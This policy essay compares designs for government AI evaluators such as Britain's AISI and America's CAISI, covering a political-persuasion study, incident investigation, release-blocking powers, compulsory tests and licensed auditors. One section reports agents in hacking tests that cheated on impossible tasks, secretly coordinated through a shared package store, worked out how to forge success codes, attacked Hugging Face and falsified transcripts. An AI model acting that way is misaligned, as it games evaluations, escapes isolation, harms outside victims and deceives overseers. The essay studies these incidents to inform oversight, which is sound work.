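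Pre-release testing is poorly suited to detecting emotional dependence, which may take months to develop, because AISI sometimes has four days. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and deceptive practices. The state alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and cognitive harm, according to 97.9 The Vibe's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Testing such a claim properly would require companies' records of how people use chatbots over time, which the US Federal Trade Commission can demand but AISI cannot.

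AISI has nevertheless studied the subject. In 2024 it asked whether people want AI to be more human-like, and in December 2025, after the renaming, it reported that about a third of British survey participants had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. A consumer regulator with borrowed researchers would probably do this work best. In Britain it would still face a legal gap, because private chatbot conversations can fall outside both the main online safety duties and the medical device rules.

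### Mass persuasion

AISI's largest study of a disputed subject is about political persuasion. Its *How do AI models persuade?* announced the study's publication in *Science* on 4 December 2025, ten months after Kyle said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. AISI said there was little evidence yet that anyone was using chatbots maliciously to persuade people on a large scale, but it wanted to know where the real risks lay.

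*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies. They measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

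| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
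| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how often people worry about campaigns that tailor messages to each voter. Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, some of them wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have helped, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they could build would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

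These are large effects for a nine-minute conversation, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. But the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

The most useful result for the argument about remits is that choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An institute that tested only frontier models would have missed this. An institute with a broad remit would have a clear reason to continue the research, whereas one confined to catastrophic risks has to present persuasion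 as a security threat.

Neither Britain's Electoral Commission nor Ofcom could do much with the results. The Commission regulates campaign spending and requires campaigners to say who is behind their digital material, but it does not check whether their arguments are true. Ofcom can make platforms act against illegal foreign interference. If a British party lawfully used a chatbot that was wrong 30% of the time, probably no regulator could stop it, and many people would not want one to.

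### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face should be the easiest case to assign, because loss of control over AI agents is central to both designs. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. Agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another through a shared store of software packages.

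METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated used the store as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success. They didn't submit the codes because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

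Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. No government body was clearly responsible for investigating it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that state laws on reporting AI incidents arguably did not apply. The White House's framework for frontier models, which officials presented to companies in early August, had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

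Officials responsible for present harms moved first. In a letter dated 4 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General et al., 2026; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). These investigators could pressure OpenAI, but they were not specialists in the behaviour of AI agents.

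At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response to the attack from the review, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR said it stood by its conclusions but had been aware during drafting that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

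According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a group of AI policy organisations asked the administration for an independent investigation. CAISI would have been a natural choice to run it, but it had no power to demand OpenAI's records. The Federation had already suggested that the government consider such a power for CAISI+, modelled on the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Under a proposal in *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), developers would report serious incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could then obtain what it needed to find the cause.

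In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter, a business-school expert, warned that badly designed rules for compulsory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering information. The greater danger here seems to be that companies may not disclose incidents unless they have to. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, whom the think tank CNAS (2026) cites, pointed out that companies can keep quiet about incidents that stay inside their own systems. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the victim already knew about the attack.

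### Whether the narrower remits protected the institutes

The British record gives only weak support to the idea that a narrow remit brings political protection. AISI received its initial £100 million before its remit was narrowed, when the government still listed bias among the institute's subjects. In November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called it the only well-resourced institute of its kind. Later estimates put its budget at about A$120 million (roughly £60 million) a year, but this isn't evidence of a cut, because the £100 million was a starting sum and not an annual budget.

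AISI's influence has grown since the renaming. AISI survived the abolition of its department, moved into the prime minister's office, and persuaded Andy Burnham to take its warnings to Parliament. Its focus on security probably helped, since a prime minister can act on a warning about hacking without getting into an argument about free speech. But by then AI agents were also breaking into real organisations, and the government would have listened to any competent institute that understood them.

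CAISI's budget grew too, from $10 million in mid-2025 to about $15 million in 2026, and the president requested $27 million for 2027. Over the same period, the White House removed CAISI's director, stopped its reports on individual models and seems to have made little use of its tests. The new name and priorities may have helped protect CAISI's existence and budget, but they did less to protect its independence.

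CAISI's work still involved politics. When it compared American models with DeepSeek's in 2025, it also measured how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Checking political statements for accuracy resembles the misinformation work that the administration wanted NIST to drop.

Legal protection might safeguard an institute better than limiting it to a few subjects. The Federation wants Congress to authorise CAISI+ for five years, with a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years and a separate study of its scientific rigour. Congress could give an institute with a broad remit the same protection.

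## Whether the evaluator should also have the power to block a model

Suppose a government evaluator is testing a new model ten days before its launch. The testers find that, even with its safeguards on, the model reliably helps a biology student with the hardest step in making a dangerous virus. The developer objects that the student could have found most of this in textbooks, and it has already told customers the launch date.

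If the evaluator can only advise, like AISI, it can explain the result to the developer but can't block the release. Developers often respond, as OpenAI did when SecureBio reported a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two sides can speak frankly because neither is preparing for court. But this developer has rejected the finding, so the model goes on sale on schedule. The evaluator can still warn ministers. It could also warn the public, though it would have to leave out the details that make the warning convincing, because they might help someone make the virus.

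An evaluator with the power to block a model would order the developer to delay its release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed something like this in June 2026. Under Anthropic's plan, which borrows from aviation regulation, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Giving the evaluator this power is the quickest way to stop a model, and the people who understand the test make the decision. But they also have to judge whether their own test was good enough. Like nuclear regulators, they might be too cautious, because they would get the blame for a disaster. The developer would also want a right of appeal, so the evaluator would need lawyers and hearings as well as scientists.

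In a divided system, the evaluator sends a written finding to a regulator, which hears the developer's reply and decides whether to block the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends this for the United States. CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department's export bureau could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. The regulator may notice that a test is weak when the testers have not, but it may also ignore a strong test or take too long to decide. With ten days left, it would need the power to order a short pause while it considered the case.

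The Atlantic Council would also limit emergency orders against models already on sale. The government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These protections against an arbitrary shutdown are sensible, but the harm standard would not work for the virus case, because an unreleased model has not harmed anyone yet, so a law on releases would need a standard based on risk.

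### The Commons committee and the government

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on 13 October 2026 by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later it published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

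One gap is that the government has no statutory power to obtain a model. AISI had this problem long before American companies withheld models from it in September 2026. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 another committee of MPs found that AISI could not get access to some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

The committee also found that nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims. Even a developer that invites an outside evaluator may control what the public learns. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

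The third gap that bears on the virus case is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees no action "when public and company safety assessments differ", as they do in the virus case. The committee wants AISI to keep the cooperation it has built up, and stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". It argues that decisions about acceptable risk should rest with the government, which answers to Parliament and can take advice from research institutions. That reasoning points to a statutory regulator separate from AISI, with AISI supplying much of the evidence.

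Parliament would first have to fill another of the ten gaps, Britain's lack of a legal definition of the harms and risks that society should accept from AI. Without that definition, a regulator that blocked a model would be vulnerable in court. A power over releases would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own testing. The committee therefore lists weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models as a separate gap. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

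A regulator for frontier models would not address many present harms. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates Britain's regulation of AI, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The business committee seems to accept that one new body would not be enough, and suggests five approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights and an international convention.

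Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. On 30 November he described his four principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and said people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. His idea of independent verification could include placing experts inside the laboratories. The government has a good argument for starting abroad. American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes. And if Britain stopped a company from selling a model in Britain, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a British hospital.

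However, even if the G20 agreed on the principle that humans must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, Britain would still have no body that could order a developer to stop. It could write a law creating that power while it negotiates. The committee is working on both, since it has asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027. The case for waiting would be stronger if an agreement were close, but the G20 includes the United States and China, and Trump's June order on frontier models ruled out mandatory licensing.

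### What developers would share

Developers can speak fairly openly to AISI or CAISI because neither can punish them. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing if their disclosures to CAISI can trigger enforcement. American developers already have a reason to be careful, since the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 after reports that another company's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards.

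Aviation provides good evidence that people confide less in a body that can punish them. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes and near misses, in return for limited immunity. They were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names from the reports before analysing them, and the FAA may not use them to punish anyone except in cases involving accidents or crimes. NASA now receives about 100,000 voluntary reports a year.

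Supporters of compulsory access reply that safety should not depend on companies' goodwill, and that a company that must hand over its model cannot threaten to withhold it. There is some evidence for their view. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about many more loss-of-control incidents than it had made public.

Legal compulsion works well for obtaining things an official can name in advance, such as a model, a test log or an incident record, but much less well for obtaining knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer may suspect that a model becomes far better at biology when it can use a particular tool, but no law can easily make the engineer tell a tester. A company may also avoid running a test if it would have to disclose a bad result, so the law would have to require certain tests as well as access to the results.

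Compulsory access would stop developers from shutting the evaluator out, but they would probably still be less candid with an evaluator that could block their models. A separate regulator helps only if the law limits what the evaluator passes on to it. If AISI forwarded every conversation, developers would treat its staff as the regulator's investigators. It could instead forward dangerous results from its own tests and keep a company's voluntary admissions confidential unless they revealed an urgent danger. The Atlantic Council usefully proposes that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what firms volunteer. Otherwise, firms would be investigated for admitting problems that their competitors could keep quiet about.

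### What accident investigators can teach evaluators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, finds their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Congress put the board inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967, but made it fully independent in 1975 because it might have to criticise the department's agencies.

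The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the law lets the president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These protections did not prevent President Trump from dismissing the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Brown sued to challenge the dismissal.

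The NTSB can demand records and testimony. It also lets manufacturers help with investigations, because their engineers know the aircraft best, but the board's own staff write the analysis. People suing for damages may not use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to resist its conclusions.

The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That is an impressive record for a body that cannot give orders, but the board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, and adoption can take decades. In 1970 it began urging railways to install automatic controls to prevent collisions. Congress required them only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

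The NTSB's record shows that expertise and publicity can give an advisory body influence, but it is better evidence for pairing an evaluator with a regulator than for relying on an evaluator alone. Many of the NTSB's recommendations go to regulators such as the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. The law also requires the Transportation Department to answer each recommendation within 90 days and to give reasons if it refuses. AISI mostly makes its recommendations to the developer, and Britain has no regulator for frontier models that could act on them.

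The board also has the advantage of making its recommendations after an accident, when there is wreckage to examine and the public is demanding action. A pre-release tester who warns of a virus that nobody has made will find it harder to get attention. The comparison works better for incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. An AI version of the NTSB could have demanded OpenAI's records, whereas METR examined what the company agreed to show it.

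### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI has proposed making tests compulsory while leaving the decision to release a model with its developer. Its June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reproduces and criticises, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would start once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. The law would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

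This would solve the access problem without giving one official control over what the public may use, which Khan recognises as an advantage. It would probably work for most faults, because few companies would want to launch a product alongside a government report describing an easy repair they had refused to make. It would do much less about the virus, because CAISI could not publish the most important details and a developer convinced that the testers were wrong could still launch on time. Khan calls catastrophic risk the weakest point in the design, since neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

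The deadline weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest. Suppose it has two teams, each evaluation occupies one team for 20 days, and the deadline is 30 days. The teams could complete about 36 evaluations a year, so 18 submissions would keep them busy only about half the time. But launches tend to cluster, and OpenAI and Anthropic released three models at almost the same time in September 2026. If three arrived together, the last would wait 20 days for a team, and its evaluation would end on day 40, ten days after the developer was free to release it. A third team would solve the problem, but Congress would have to pay for staff who seemed underused for much of the year.

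An interruption in testing could have the same effect as a queue. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after its security incident in July. Under a 30-day deadline, a developer that submitted a model on the first day of that pause could have released it about a month before those tests resumed. A government that disliked testing could also undermine the law without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's staff and letting the deadlines pass.

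More money would help CAISI, but slowly, because even after Congress approved it, CAISI would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. Khan thinks that at about $100 million a year, the sum implied by a draft House bill, the main limits would be the cost of expert staff and classified computing facilities.

Khan suggests giving an overloaded evaluator a limited extension rather than letting the model through automatically. Drug regulation offers another possibility. An American company may begin the first human trials of a new drug 30 days after it applies unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, and the FDA can still stop the trials if it finds a danger. When a company later applies to sell the drug, the FDA has a target date for its decision, but a missed date does not count as approval.

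Deadlines can affect even an agency that can refuse approval. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the study could not prove that haste caused the problems. Still, the finding is a reason to let evaluators ask for more time when a result looks strange.

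The law must also specify which version of a model CAISI tests. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. If the thresholds were too loose, a company could submit a weak version and then release a much more capable one. AISI saw how much the choice of version can matter when it tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, so more staff would not give CAISI a reliable test for every danger. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop methods with the companies whose models it would test. Some cooperation is unavoidable, but a company that helps choose a test may favour one that its own model passes. Khan therefore wants CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over them.

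### Private auditors with a government licence

Governments could also license private firms to examine developers, as the draft Great American AI Act would. Private firms can pay salaries close to those at AI companies, and several firms can take on more work than one small institute. Under OpenAI's blueprint, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and CAISI would certify other organisations to carry out technical assessments.

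But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose the client by writing a severe report. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

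This is unusually strong evidence that how auditors are paid affects their honesty, although the experiment changed several things at once. AI auditing could be harder to fix. The Gujarat researchers could measure the same chimney again, but two competent teams may disagree about how much a model would help someone make a virus. By Khan's count, there are also only about five frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one client could lose a fifth of its market.

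Khan asks whether the United States needs private auditors at all, since there are only a handful of AI developers to audit. The US programme for checking the security of cloud services relies on private auditors because the government could not handle the number of assessments itself. Government staff could assess AI developers directly, and they could use classified information about weapons more easily. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private auditors may make sense if the number of models and internal uses grows.

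OpenAI's annual audits would also mainly check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A developer with ambitious promises could therefore fail an audit that one with a vague framework could pass easily. Even an auditor that looked beyond the framework would need someone to act on its report. The draft Great American AI Act would let a developer disregard its auditor's recommendations, so in the virus case the developer could still launch the model. If the law instead required an auditor's approval before a sale, a private company would in effect decide whether the public could have the model. A regulator could make that decision itself, choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all frontier developers.
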